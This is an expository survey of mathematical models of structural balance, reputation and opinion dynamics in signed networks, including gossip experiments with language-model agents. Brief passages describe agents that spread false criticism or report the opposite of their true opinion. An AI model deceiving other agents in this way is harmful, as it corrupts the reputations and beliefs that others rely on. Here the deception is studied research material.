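Suppose agents 1 and 2 like each other with strength 3 and both dislike agent 3 with strength 1, while agent 3 likes both of them with strength 1. Under the influence rule, agent 3 keeps liking agent 2 because agent 1, whom it likes, also likes agent 2. It keeps liking agent 1 because agent 2 does. Agents 1 and 2 confirm each other's dislike of agent 3. In the end, everyone likes agents 1 and 2 and dislikes agent 3, including agent 3 itself, which takes its view of itself from the two agents it likes. The network is unbalanced because agents 1 and 2 never come to like agent 3 back.

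Under the homophily rule, agents 1 and 3 compare their attitudes and find that they both like agent 2, so their attitudes toward each other increase by the same amount. The starting gap of 2 between these attitudes never closes, but it soon becomes small relative to the attitudes as they grow, and all three agents end up as friends.

Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer (2012), in *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation*, proved that this contrast holds generally. The homophily rule leads to balance from almost any initial attitudes. The influence rule does so when attitudes are mutual, but only in special cases when they are not. It groups agents both by how they judge others and by how others judge them, and the two groupings need not match.

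Mei, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Social Balance and Convergent Appraisals via Homophily and Influence Mechanisms*, found the same difference in versions where agents update in steps and attitudes stay finite. They ran the homophily version 27,000 times with eight agents and random one-sided attitudes. No attitude faded away in any run, a result their theorem links to reaching balance. In the influence version, the chance of reaching balance from a random start fell towards zero as groups grew.

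Traag and colleagues also had agents using the two rules compete. Agents cooperated with those they liked, which lowered their own payoff by 1 and raised the other agent's by b, and agents with higher payoffs reproduced more. Homophily agents tended to displace influence agents even when b was fairly small. Against agents that never cooperated, influence agents failed at every value of b tested, up to 20, while homophily agents were more likely than not to take over once b exceeded about 1.72√n, or 8.6 for 25 agents. One reason may be that homophily agents can learn whether another agent cooperates by asking it how it treats others, while influence agents only ask others how they feel about that agent.

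Adding reciprocity can make the influence rule lead to balance. In a model described by Vaccario and colleagues, each agent's attitude towards another also drifts towards the other's attitude towards it. Simulated groups consistently reached balance when reciprocity had a weight between 0.2 and 1 and influence had the remainder.

A developer could easily build either rule into a group of software agents. An agent that collects references about a colleague before rating it roughly follows the influence rule, and one that compares its own ratings with the colleague's roughly follows homophily. Under these models, collecting references is more likely than comparing ratings to leave some agents liking colleagues that dislike them.

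### Keeping attitudes finite

Real attitudes can't become infinite, as they do in the model. Marvel and colleagues reply that the model is about the signs of the attitudes, which settle before the attitudes become infinite. In group A, the last sign changes about halfway to that point. They suggest that once the signs have settled, other processes would take over, such as the two camps ceasing to deal with each other.

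*Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) raises a related problem that this reply doesn't cover. The model has no resting state in which attitudes stay moderate. It can predict the sides once a conflict has begun, but it cannot explain what starts one or how the parties return to peace.

Kułakowski and colleagues use the simplest bounded version, multiplying each attitude's rate of change by 1 − x_ij²/R², where R is a chosen limit. This factor is close to 1 for weak attitudes and falls to zero at R and −R, so attitudes change more slowly as they approach either limit. In simulations with R = 5, groups took as long to reach balance as they did without a limit.

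But a limit can make jammed states stable. Vaccario and colleagues show that, without self-attitudes, an arrangement with every tie at its limit withstands small disturbances if each tie belongs to more balanced triads than unbalanced ones. Three camps of three meet this condition. If their ties are disturbed slightly, they return to their limits, whereas without a limit a slight difference between ties would grow until two camps merged.

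Mei and colleagues avoid choosing a limit on the strength of attitudes. In their homophily version, agent i updates its attitude towards agent j by multiplying its attitude towards each agent by j's attitude towards the same agent, adding up the products, and dividing by the total strength of its own attitudes. Because this is a kind of weighted average, no attitude can become stronger than the group's strongest initial attitude.

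Updating in full steps can change which agents end up as friends. In group A, agent 1's new attitude towards agent 2 is 1 × (−2)/4 = −0.5, and towards agent 3 it is 3 × (−2)/4 = −1.5. Agent 2's new attitude towards agent 3 is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. After one step, agents 2 and 3 are friends and agent 1, rather than agent 3, is the outcast. All three ties reversed because the agents, whose self-attitudes were zero, discarded their old attitudes. Mei and colleagues also describe a version in which agents keep part of the old attitude at each step. If they keep most of it, the weak friendship between agents 1 and 3 turns negative first, and agent 3 is the outcast again.

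In *Structural Balance via Gradient Flows over Signed Graphs*, Cisneros-Velarde, Friedkin and colleagues object to self-attitudes because Heider's theory doesn't include them and they affect every other tie. The sum for x_ij includes the term x_ij × (x_ii + x_jj), so growing self-confidence strengthens the existing attitude. If three agents all start with attitudes of −1 toward one another, their hostility fades towards zero without self-attitudes, but with them it eases to about −0.89 and then grows without limit.

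It is unclear how much of Marvel and colleagues' result holds without self-attitudes. For mutual ties, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues' simulations reached balance from random starts, and Vaccario and colleagues expect the result to hold, but nobody has proved it.

Findings conflict for one-sided ties. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues report that the influence rule reaches balance from random one-sided starts once self-attitudes are removed. Vaccario and colleagues cite other work in which the rule often fails to reach balance, with jammed states appearing in groups as small as five. The results probably differ because the models keep attitudes finite in different ways. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues rescale all attitudes together, which preserves their proportions, while the other models cap each tie separately.

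If attitudes fade over time, a group can settle into indifference instead of splitting. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version of the model by Goto and colleagues in which every tie decays towards zero at a rate β while third parties influence it as before. If the attitudes among n agents start with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, they grow only when the leading eigenvalue, about 2σ√n, exceeds β. The critical group size is therefore about (β/2σ)². With β = 20 and σ = 1, groups of fewer than about 100 agents become indifferent and larger ones split into two camps. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* describes a related model in which each tie tends to return to a historical level. In that model, a peaceful group splits when sensitivity to third parties rises past a threshold, and peace returns only when sensitivity falls well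 below that threshold.

Another way to keep attitudes finite is to allow only the values −1, 0 and 1. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Structural Balance and Interpersonal Appraisals Dynamics*, using a rule that combines reciprocity, influence and homophily and updates one attitude at a time. They proved that, with probability 1, every existing triad becomes balanced in finite time, even in groups where many agents have no tie to each other.

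### How one agent can choose the camps

Since the starting attitudes determine the outcome, an agent that changes its own attitudes at the start can change the camps. *Active influence in dynamical models of structural balance in social networks* (Summers and Shames, 2013) proved that in the X² model with mutual ties, any single agent can produce any balanced outcome this way, whatever the other ties are.

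Agent 3 in group A can avoid becoming the outcast by softening its tie with agent 2 from −2 to −0.5. That tie is then the weakest of the three, so it reverses and everyone becomes friends. Agent 3 can also break up agents 1 and 2 by making both of its own ties stronger than their friendship, which has strength 3. If it raises its tie with agent 1 to 4 and lowers its tie with agent 2 to −5, the friendship between 1 and 2 becomes the weakest tie and turns hostile, leaving agents 1 and 3 against agent 2.

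In the general proof, agent i produces a particular division by choosing a list of numbers with the right signs and making it the leading eigenvector. To be an eigenvector, the list must meet n conditions, one for each agent's sum. Agent i can satisfy them all because it can adjust n numbers, its ties with the n − 1 others and its self-attitude. The list's eigenvalue must also be the largest, so that no other pattern grows faster. Changing one agent's row and column can lift at most one eigenvalue above the old maximum, so agent i gives its list an eigenvalue above that maximum, and all the others stay below it.

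The smaller the change an agent needs, the more influential it is by this measure. Summers and Shames illustrated this with 45 countries. They estimated the tie between each pair of countries from United Nations votes between 1946 and 2008, then multiplied it by the sizes of the two economies. The United States needed the smallest change to make every country friendly, though this weighting favours large economies.

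The proof assumes that agents have more power than most would have. To calculate the right change, an agent needs to know every tie in the group. It can also make its own ties as strong as it likes, and some outcomes may require extreme ones. Because ties are mutual, an agent that changes its attitude towards another also changes the other's attitude towards it. A software agent that edits only its own ratings could not do this.

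## Can camps form without anyone seeking consistency?

The rules in the last two sections require agents to consider how others get on with third parties. But camps can also form among agents that never consider whether their friendships are consistent with one another. This can happen when agents befriend those who resemble them, judge one another's conduct, or copy whoever is doing best.

### Friendship between similar agents

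Suppose each agent holds a view on one yes-or-no issue and befriends those who share it. The agents split into a yes camp and a no camp, and every triad is balanced, although the agents in each pair compared only their own two views.

This no longer holds when there are more issues. Say two agents are friends if they agree on most of three issues. A might agree with B on the first two and with C on the last two, while B and C agree only on the middle one. Then A's two friends are enemies. If all views are random, 62.5% of triads are balanced with three issues and 60% with nine, and the share approaches 50% as issues are added. So similarity between agents with fixed, random views produces only a few more balanced triads than deciding each friendship by coin toss would.

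Pham, Korbel and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical social triad statistics can be explained with dyadic homophylic interactions*, got much more balance by letting agents change their views. Each agent in their model has a fixed set of contacts and G yes-or-no opinions. Contacts are friends if they agree on most issues and enemies otherwise. An agent feels stress when it disagrees with friends or agrees with enemies:

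stress = −(α/G) × (total agreement with friends) + ((1 − α)/G) × (total agreement with enemies)

Agreement between two agents is the number of issues they agree on minus the number they disagree on, and α is the weight given to friends. At each step, a randomly chosen agent considers reversing one opinion, which may also turn some friends into enemies or enemies into friends. It makes the change if its stress would not rise. If its stress would rise by Δ, it makes the change with probability e^(−βΔ), so agents rarely accept extra stress when β is high.

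No agent in this model knows how its contacts regard one another. But friends become more alike and enemies less alike, and two agents that both closely resemble a third also resemble each other. When β was high enough, nearly all triads in the simulations became balanced. Most consisted of two friends with a shared enemy when α was low, and of three friends when α was high. The agents could all become friends only if friends had more weight than enemies.

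Pham and colleagues compared the model with data from Pardus, an online game whose players list their friends and enemies. They took the contacts among 4,232 active players, gave each player nine random opinions, and ran the model on that network. For each kind of triad, the table shows how many standard deviations the count was above or below the number expected if the signs were shuffled among the same ties.

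| Triad | Pardus players | Best-fitting simulation |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 71 | 52 |
| + − − | 47 | 46 |
| + + − | −112 | −99 |
| − − − | −5 | −8 |

The match is close, but Pham and colleagues chose α and β to fit these same four numbers, and they had no data on what the players thought. The result therefore shows only that similarity could have produced the pattern. The model also roughly reproduced the sizes of the friendly clusters in the game, though with different values of α and β.

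Another explanation of the same game does involve third parties. *Virtual social science* (2018) reports that triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends, is enough to explain several features of networks of friendly interaction. Peixoto (2022), in *Disentangling Homophily, Community Structure, and Triadic Closure in Networks*, warns that such mechanisms leave traces in a network that are hard to tell apart.

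Experiments are better than finished networks for testing whether people seek consistency. Galesic, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evidence confirms that triadic social balance can be achieved through dyadic interactions*, followed 480 people interacting in groups. They compared a model in which people try to reduce imbalance in their triads (groups of three) with one in which people attend only to their direct relationships, and found that balance can arise even in the second case. This doesn't show that people always ignore triads. In an earlier model, described in *Balance and fragmentation in societies with homophily and social balance* (Pham, Alexander and colleagues, 2021), societies always reached balance if agents considered a large enough share of their triads as well as their similarity to one another.

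Similarity doesn't always lead to friendship, either. *The Structure of Negative Social Ties in Rural Village Networks* found that villagers tended to dislike people who were similar to them, such as those of the same sex. This is probably because similar people meet more often, which gives them more chances to become enemies as well as friends. But the study compared traits such as sex, age and health, and people who share those may still have different opinions.

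Pairs that react only to their own past dealings have no comparable reason to form camps. About 60% of the one-way ties in the Pardus data were friendly. At that rate, about 50% of triads would be balanced if each pair's sign were independent of every other pair's, but about 85% were balanced.

Agents that judge one another only from their own dealings can still produce outcasts. If a tester breaks everyone's scripts, nine colleagues may each come to dislike it from their own experience. The group then looks like a balanced split of nine against one. If two agents behave this way and also dislike each other, every triad containing both consists of three mutual enemies, so the group is no longer balanced.

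### Judging how others treat third parties

In the donation game, one agent, the donor, can pay a small cost to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit. If the two will never meet again, a self-interested donor has a reason to help only if other agents find out and treat it better as a result. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it depends on how observers judge donors. Three possible rules are:

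| What the observer sees | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for an agent it likes | good | good | good |
| Refusal to help an agent it likes | bad | bad | bad |
| Help for an agent it dislikes | bad | good | good |
| Refusal to help an agent it dislikes | good | good | bad |

Suppose donors help only agents they like, and each observer judges privately, using its own view of the recipient. Write a friendly attitude as +1 and a hostile one as −1. When agent j meets agent k, it helps if x_jk is +1 and refuses if x_jk is −1. Under stern judging, observer i approves of j if this treatment matches i's own view of k. Its new attitude is therefore

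x_ij = x_ik × x_jk.

This applies the homophily rule from the previous section to one third party at a time. Agents that only want to reward good conduct end up favouring those who share their friends and enemies.

Suppose a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer all like one another, except that the reviewer dislikes the planner after misreading a message.

1. The coder helps the planner. The reviewer sees help for a bad agent and turns against the coder.
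2. The tester helps the planner, and the reviewer turns against the tester too.
3. The reviewer refuses to help the coder. The other three all like the coder, so they turn against the reviewer.

The group is now balanced, with the reviewer alone against the rest. Everyone has followed the same moral rule, and the only mistake was one misread message.

If nobody makes further mistakes and each agent thinks well of itself, a finite group always ends up balanced under this rule. Suppose that in a group of ten, nine agents meet the tenth as donors, one after another. Everyone judges each donor by how it treated the tenth, so agents that share an opinion of the tenth end up approving of one another and disapproving of the rest. As with the local rule for repairing triads, such a run of meetings will eventually happen unless the group reaches balance some other way first.

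Which camps form depends on the starting attitudes and on who happens to meet whom. If all starting patterns are equally likely, then all balanced endings are equally likely too, for the same reason as in the previous section. Ten agents therefore again have a 1 in 512 chance of all becoming friends.

In *Exact cluster dynamics of indirect reciprocity in complete graphs* (2024), Bae, Shimada and Baek proved that stern judging almost always splits a fully connected group into two hostile camps as the group grows. They also found that one small change to this rule, approving when a good donor helps a bad recipient, makes large groups friendly instead.

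Simple standing is even more forgiving, because helping never counts as bad. When a group is split into two camps, an agent that helps a member of its own camp also makes a good impression on the other camp. If members of the other camp then help that agent in return, its friends come to like them. With three or more agents, the all-friendly state is the only one in which attitudes stop changing, and the group can reach it from any other state. Once one agent has helped another, everyone likes the agent that helped. If each of the others then helps that first agent, everyone likes them too.

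The two rules also handle errors differently. Suppose ten agents are all friends, except that i has wrongly come to dislike j. Under stern judging, i changes its mind the next time j is the donor, because j helps someone i likes. But if another agent helps j before then, i turns against the helper, and if i refuses to help j, the others turn against i. When all meetings are equally likely, the error has a 50% chance of spreading before i corrects it. Under simple standing, the error spreads only if i refuses to help j, so the chance is 10%.

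Camps cannot form under any of these rules when reputations are public and shared, because camps require observers to disagree about the same agent. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses such a system in its indirect-reciprocity model. Each agent has a single reputation, good or bad, which a fixed rule updates based on the agent's action, its current reputation and its partner's reputation. However, a wrong entry changes everyone's view of an agent at once, so an agent wrongly marked as bad may get no help until it has a chance to restore its reputation.

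Image scoring has a similar effect even without a shared record. Observers ignore the recipient's standing, so everyone who sees an action judges it the same way. Once every agent has acted, everyone agrees on each agent's standing. After that, donors help agents in good standing and refuse those in bad standing. Because helping earns good standing and refusing earns bad standing, each donor takes on its recipient's standing, until the agents' standings are all good or all bad. The group never splits into two camps, but it may end up with everyone hostile to everyone else.

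### Copying whoever does best

Agents may also come to favour their own group because they score higher by doing so. Suppose a helper loses 1 point, the recipient gains 5, and half of all meetings are with outsiders. Over 20 meetings in which it can help, an agent that helps everyone loses 20 points, and one that helps only its own group loses 10. If both receive help equally often, the agent that excludes outsiders finishes 10 points ahead, and others that copy successful agents will copy it. Once every agent excludes outsiders, half the help disappears, and each agent's net gain falls from 80 points to 40, assuming it receives help as often as it gives it.

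This advantage depends on outsiders continuing to help an agent that refuses to help them. Reputation could remove the advantage, but not if agents mostly interact with their own group and care only about their standing within it.

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand simulated a richer version in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018). Their agents played a donation game. Each agent had a level of prejudice against outsiders and a strategy for deciding whom to help based on reputation. Agents with the same level of prejudice formed a group. They updated both traits by copying agents who had earned more, either within their own group or across the whole population.

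Cooperation and prejudice evolved together, with agents directing their help towards their own group. More interaction within groups promoted both. Prejudice took hold less easily when agents dealt with and learned from outsiders, and when the population had more distinct subgroups, which let unprejudiced groups cooperate with one another.

Whitaker said it was feasible that autonomous machines able to identify with a group and copy others could one day become prejudiced. He argued that copying higher earners doesn't require much intelligence. But the simulated agents in the study followed a few simple rules, and the researchers did not test robots, language models or any other AI system. Their results suggest a possible mechanism but do not show how likely it is in real machines. For the mechanism to operate among software agents, they would need some way to compare payoffs and copy strategies.

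### Gossip and reputation among language-model agents

The rule that language-model agents use to judge one another's behaviour affects whether they would split into camps. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked two language models to judge moves in a game with two co-players. Given only basic information, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in almost every case, whatever the players' reputations. Their judgements were close to image scoring, which doesn't produce camps. A developer who instructed agents to punish anyone who helps a bad agent would move them towards stern judging.

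In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played the donation game with gossip. No pair met more than once, so a self-interested agent had a reason to help only if its reputation mattered. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Agents then used these messages and their own memories to decide whom to help.

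In games with no fixed end, agents based on six of the eight models tested never helped anyone without gossip, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, the rate ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model. In games with a known last round, where self-interested agents have no reason to help, reasoning models still mostly refused, while some chat models helped.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often agents helped, what they earned and how equal the earnings were, but they did not look for camps or measure who helped whom. They came closest when they added two agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair.

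The results offer weak, indirect evidence against a split. A group split into two equal camps would help slightly less than half the time in every run. Agents based on Qwen3-235B helped 69% of the time on average, but the five runs differed about as much as possible. This suggests that nearly everyone helped in some runs and almost no one did in others, which looks more like image scoring than a split. Only a record of who helped whom could settle the question.

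The public messages may also have made a split less likely. All the agents read the same messages, which made them similar to a shared reputation, although each agent could interpret them differently. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with just a 1 or 0 and didn't tell agents which was good, cooperation fell sharply.

Other experiments with language models also focus on individual conduct:

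- Pires (2025) inferred the judging rules that language models use, then tested in a simulated population how well those rules sustain cooperation.
- In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), agents score one another from −1 to +1 on their contributions to a common fund. These scores could be charted as a signed network, but if agents all judge the same contributions, they will probably agree about who deserves a low score.
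- *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) let agents gossip and choose whom to deal with. It reports clusters of cooperating agents and the isolation of exploitative ones, which is closer to a group with outcasts than to two rival camps.

Chen (2026) notes in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that earlier studies of this kind consider only the reputation of individuals, and that none tests an individual's record against its group membership.

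Agents may also gossip less outside experiments designed around gossip. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found that gossip about absent third parties was less common on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, than on PTT, a human discussion forum. Agents that rarely hear how others treat third parties have little basis for stern judging, unless they can watch the encounters themselves.

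## How do friendships and enmities shape opinions on an issue?

The models so far explain who ends up liking whom, but most leave out agents' opinions on anything else, such as whether the software is ready for release. Attitudes and opinions affect each other, because an agent may listen more to colleagues it likes and may come to like colleagues who agree with it. In the earliest models of opinion change, agents only moved towards one another's opinions, and later models added hostility.

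### Averaging

In DeGroot's model from 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it listens to:

new x_i = the sum, over every agent j, of w_ij × x_j

Here x_j is agent j's opinion and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives it. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose opinions run from 0 (wait) to 1 (release now), and the planner starts at 0.9, the coder at 0.3 and the tester at 0.6. In each round, every agent gives half the weight to its own opinion and half to one other agent's. The planner listens to the coder, the coder to the tester, and the tester to the planner. After one round their opinions are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.75, so the widest gap has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The gap halves every round, and all three opinions approach 0.6.

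*Economic Networks* (2022) shows that agents are guaranteed to reach consensus if their network is strongly connected and aperiodic. Strongly connected means that every agent can influence every other, directly or through others. Aperiodic means that opinions don't circulate in a fixed cycle, as they would if two agents swapped opinions every round. Under these conditions, after enough rounds, every agent's opinion is a mixture of everyone's starting opinions, so any two mixtures overlap. The widest gap between opinions therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time that many rounds pass.

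Agents can also reach consensus without strong connection. If the planner ignores everyone else and all the others listen to it, directly or indirectly, they all end up with the planner's opinion. But if two agents ignore everyone else and disagree with each other, there is no consensus.

Agents can also be partly stubborn. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, they keep giving some weight to their starting opinions. If two agents start at 1 and 0, and each gives half its weight to its own starting opinion and half to the other's current opinion, they settle at 2/3 and 1/3. Wang, Luo and Gao (2022), in *Co-evolution of Opinion and Social Tie Dynamics Towards Structural Balance*, observe that averaging models naturally produce consensus, and that any other outcome usually requires an added feature such as stubbornness.

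### Ignoring distant opinions

Some models also limit how much two agents can disagree and still influence each other. In the model Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, pairs of agents meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a limit d, both move closer, at most to the midpoint. Otherwise neither changes. With d = 0.2, agents with opinions of 0.5 and 0.6 might both move to 0.55, but agents at 0.4 and 0.7 would keep their opinions.

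If opinions start out spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 1/(2d) clusters of agreement remain, because each cluster can draw in opinions up to roughly d away on either side. With d = 0.5, the formula gives one cluster, which is consensus. With d = 0.2, it gives 2.5, which in practice usually means two large clusters. These are too far apart to influence each other, so the disagreement is permanent.

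The two clusters are not factions in the sense used so far, because their members don't dislike one another and would start converging again if something brought their opinions within range.

### Moving towards the opposite of an enemy's opinion

Altafini's model (2013) brings in hostile ties. Opinions now lie on a scale with a neutral point at 0, such as −1 for waiting and +1 for releasing. Each agent moves towards its friends' opinions and towards the opposite of its enemies' opinions. If all ties are equally strong,

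rate of change of x_i = the sum, over every other agent j, of (s_ij × x_j − x_i),

where s_ij is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy.

The table compares two groups of three agents whose opinions start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. In the first group, agent 3 is hostile to both of the others. In the second, only agents 2 and 3 are hostile to each other.

| Time | Agent 3 hostile to both | Only agents 2 and 3 hostile |
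|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.36, 0.22, −0.02 | 0.55, 0.18, 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.23, 0.20, −0.16 | 0.33, 0.11, 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20, −0.20 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.08 |
| Limit | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |

When agent 3 is hostile to both agents 1 and 2, the triad is balanced, and reversing the sign of agent 3's opinion turns the problem into ordinary averaging. This works because agents 1 and 2 move towards the opposite of agent 3's opinion. The three numbers become 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6, which average 0.2, so agents 1 and 2 settle at 0.2 and agent 3 at −0.2. The same method works for any balanced network, because such a network has at most two camps and we can reverse the opinions of one of them.

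When only agents 2 and 3 are hostile to each other, reversing some agents' opinions cannot make every tie friendly. If the opinions have stopped changing, each agent's opinion equals the average of its friends' opinions and its enemies' reversed opinions. For the agent with the strongest opinion, this is possible only if every number in the average equals its own opinion. The other two opinions must therefore be equally strong, and the same reasoning applies to those agents. So agent 1 must agree with both agents 2 and 3, while agents 2 and 3 must hold opposite opinions, which is possible only if all three opinions are zero.

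This second outcome is consensus only in the formal sense that everyone holds the same opinion. No agent has persuaded another, the starting opinions have no effect on the result, and agents 2 and 3 are still enemies. In this example, even the relative disagreement never changes, because agent 1's opinion stays three times as strong as agent 2's while both shrink toward zero. Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks*, call this kind of outcome difficult to justify from real-world observations.

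Altafini's rule also needs a neutral point that all agents share, as Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2014) point out in *Emergent Behaviors over Signed Random Dynamical Networks*. Suppose the same three opinions lay on a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. Relative to neutral, they would be 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. The balanced group would end at about 0.53, 0.53 and 0.47, and the unbalanced one at 0.5. Ordinary averaging doesn't need a neutral point, because it depends only on the differences between opinions. The neutral point is fairly clear for "release or wait", but for "how many weeks of testing do we need?" it isn't obvious what the opposite of three weeks would be.

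The 2014 paper also extended the result to agents that meet at random, provided each encounter has a small enough effect. Balanced groups again end with opposite opinions of equal strength, and unbalanced ones end at zero. Shi and colleagues offer another reading of Altafini's rule, in which a hostile agent reports the opposite of its true opinion and the receiver believes it. A software agent could therefore follow the rule without holding any attitude towards the agent deceiving it.

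### Pushing opinions apart

In Shi and colleagues' 2016 model, enemies' opinions move apart. If agents 2 and 3, at 0.3 and 0.6, each move away by a tenth of the gap, they end up at 0.27 and 0.63. Two enemies with the same opinion stay where they are, whereas under Altafini's rule both would move towards the opposite view.

With this rule, the opinions in the unbalanced triad from the table no longer fade to zero. If all ties act continuously and the push between enemies is b times as strong as the pull between friends, the gap between agents 2 and 3 changes at a rate of (2b − 1) times its size. When b is below one half, their shared friend pulls them together and all three agree on 0.6, their original average. When b is above one half, agents 2 and 3 move apart without limit while agent 1 stays in the middle.

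Shi and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of any size in which agents meet at random. Opinions either converge to agreement or diverge, and if they diverge, the difference between every two agents' opinions grows without bound.

Real opinion scales usually have upper and lower limits. With such limits, a balanced network splits into camps at the two extremes if enemies push each other's opinions apart strongly enough. If the network is unbalanced but friendly ties alone connect everyone, each agent swings between the extremes forever. A fully connected group with weak balance also moves to the extremes, but since there are only two, at least two of any three mutually hostile camps must end up with the same opinion.

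### When opinions and ties change together

The last two models keep the ties fixed, so a group that starts with two camps still has two camps at the end. Wang and colleagues let ties change as well, using two rules:

- An agent's opinion changes at a rate equal to the sum of the other agents' opinions and its own, each multiplied by the strength of its tie with that agent.
- A tie changes at a rate equal to the product of the two agents' opinions, so it warms if they are on the same side of neutral and cools if they are on opposite sides.

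If V is the list of opinions and W the table of ties, the rules are dV/dt = WV and dW/dt = VVᵀ. Together they imply

dW/dt = W² + C,

where C is a table that depends only on the starting opinions and ties. This is Marvel and colleagues' equation with a constant added. So third parties affect each tie, although each pair compares only its own two opinions. The opinions carry the influence, because a friend's opinion shifts an agent's own, which then alters its ties with everyone else.

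Wang and colleagues proved that in a fully connected group with mutual ties, either the network becomes balanced or all opinions fade to zero, for almost all starting values. The sum of the squared opinions cannot rise and then fall, so the group can't alternate between strong and weak opinions. In simulations, opinions faded only in a few specially constructed cases, such as one in which every agent started with a negative tie to itself.

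The condition for a split is easiest to see when the agents start as strangers, with all ties at zero. Suppose three agents hold opinions of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. The tie between agents 1 and 2 immediately becomes friendly, and their ties with agent 3 become hostile. All opinions then grow in the same proportion, and both opinions and ties become infinite at a time of about 1.4. If the opinions were twice as strong, this would take half as long. Strangers therefore split whenever there is at least one agent on each side of the issue. If ten strangers pick sides by tossing coins, the chance that they all become friends is again 1 in 512.

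Enemies can remain enemies even when they nearly agree. If two agents have a tie of −1 and opinions of 0.50 and 0.51, their hostility widens the difference until they end up on opposite sides.

Wang and colleagues tested their model on Zachary's karate club. They gave two members opposite opinions, made everyone else neutral, and set all existing ties to slightly friendly. The model put all but two of the 34 members in the right camp. On a network of political blogs, they gave the model the true side of a random 20% of blogs, and it predicted sides with an average accuracy of 97%. These tests show that a model can guess sides from a few known members and the pattern of contacts, but not that opinions and ties actually changed as the model describes.

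A different approach combines the local rule for repairing triads with a limit on disagreement. In the model of Parravano, Andina-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2016), in *Bounded Confidence under Preferential Flip*, an agent averages its opinion with those of friends no further away than ε. It ignores its enemies completely. When a triad needs repair, opinions determine which tie changes:

- Among three mutual enemies, the two with the closest opinions become friends.
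- If one agent's two friends are hostile to each other, they make up with probability p. Otherwise, the friendship with the larger gap in opinion ends.

If a planner with an opinion of 0.5 is friends with a coder at 0.2 and a tester at 0.9, but the coder and tester are enemies, the planner ends its friendship with the tester unless the coder and tester become friends.

In simulations, as under the original rule, the group split when p was below one half and became all-friendly when p was above it. But the agents now divided by opinion, and from random starting conditions, everyone in one camp always held lower opinions than everyone in the other. This happened even with ε = 0, when no opinion ever changed.

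The limit ε controls agreement within each camp. When ε was above about 0.25, each camp settled on a single opinion, typically near 1/4 in one camp and 3/4 in the other. In one run with ε = 0.1, 40 agents ended up with five opinions, two in one camp and three in the other. When p is below one half, making agents more open-minded brings agreement within each camp but not between them. Even when agents listened to all their friends, however distant their opinions, two opinions remained.

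Sorting by opinion also shortened the time needed to reach balance, which grows like exp(N²) for N agents under the original rule. With ε = 0.2, the time grew almost as slowly as under the constrained rule, even though agents did not have to check how a change would affect the rest of the group.

When Parravano and colleagues gave agents two issues instead of one, enemies sometimes ended up with similar views on one of them. If all the agents agree on an issue at the start, they still agree on it after the group splits into two camps. A group can therefore agree on a release date, for example, while its two camps disagree about a budget.

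Parravano and colleagues' model assumes that everyone knows everyone. So does Wang and colleagues' proof, although they also simulated groups with missing ties. Mei and colleagues proved a result without that assumption, for a version of their 2020 model that adds a yes-or-no opinion. Each step picks two agents, i and j, at least one of whom has an attitude towards the other. If i has none towards j, it copies j's attitude towards it. Otherwise, one of three things happens at random:

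- Agent i adopts j's opinion if it likes j, or the opposite opinion if it dislikes j.
- Agent i comes to like j if they agree, or to dislike j if they don't.
- Agent i revises its attitude using the original mix of reciprocity, influence and homophily.

As long as each of the three has some chance of happening, the group settles in finite time with probability 1. It ends up as either one camp with a single opinion or two camps with opposite opinions. The theorem doesn't give the odds of a split. All the agents may end up friendly and in agreement, which is consensus in both senses.

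Without an issue, Mei and colleagues could guarantee only that every triad becomes balanced. In the earlier ring, A, B, C and D are friends in a chain, but D and A are enemies. The ring has no triads, so the agents find nothing to repair. With an issue, the friendships require all four to agree, while the hostility requires D and A to disagree. Until a tie changes, at least one pair's opinions conflict with their tie. The agents therefore keep changing their opinions and ties until the ring is consistent, and none needs to see beyond its own contacts to do so.

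Other rules can produce more than two groups. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Aghbolagh and colleagues in which agents attract each other if their opinions differ by less than one threshold and repel each other if they differ by more than another. The two thresholds determine whether the group ends with one, two or several opinions. In a model by Holme and Newman, which Parravano and colleagues summarise, agents have no enemies and either copy a contact's opinion or replace a contact with someone who already agrees with them. Changing the balance between copying and replacing takes the population from near-consensus to many separate clusters.

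### Consensus among agents that reason

Software agents may exchange statements they can't average, such as "the tests pass" or "if the database is down, the release will fail". *BeliefFlow* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) models agents that revise logical beliefs. Each agent ranks the possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. When it receives a message, it moves the situations that fit the message up the ranking and keeps as much of the old order as it can. A sceptical agent may need to hear the same message several times before accepting it.

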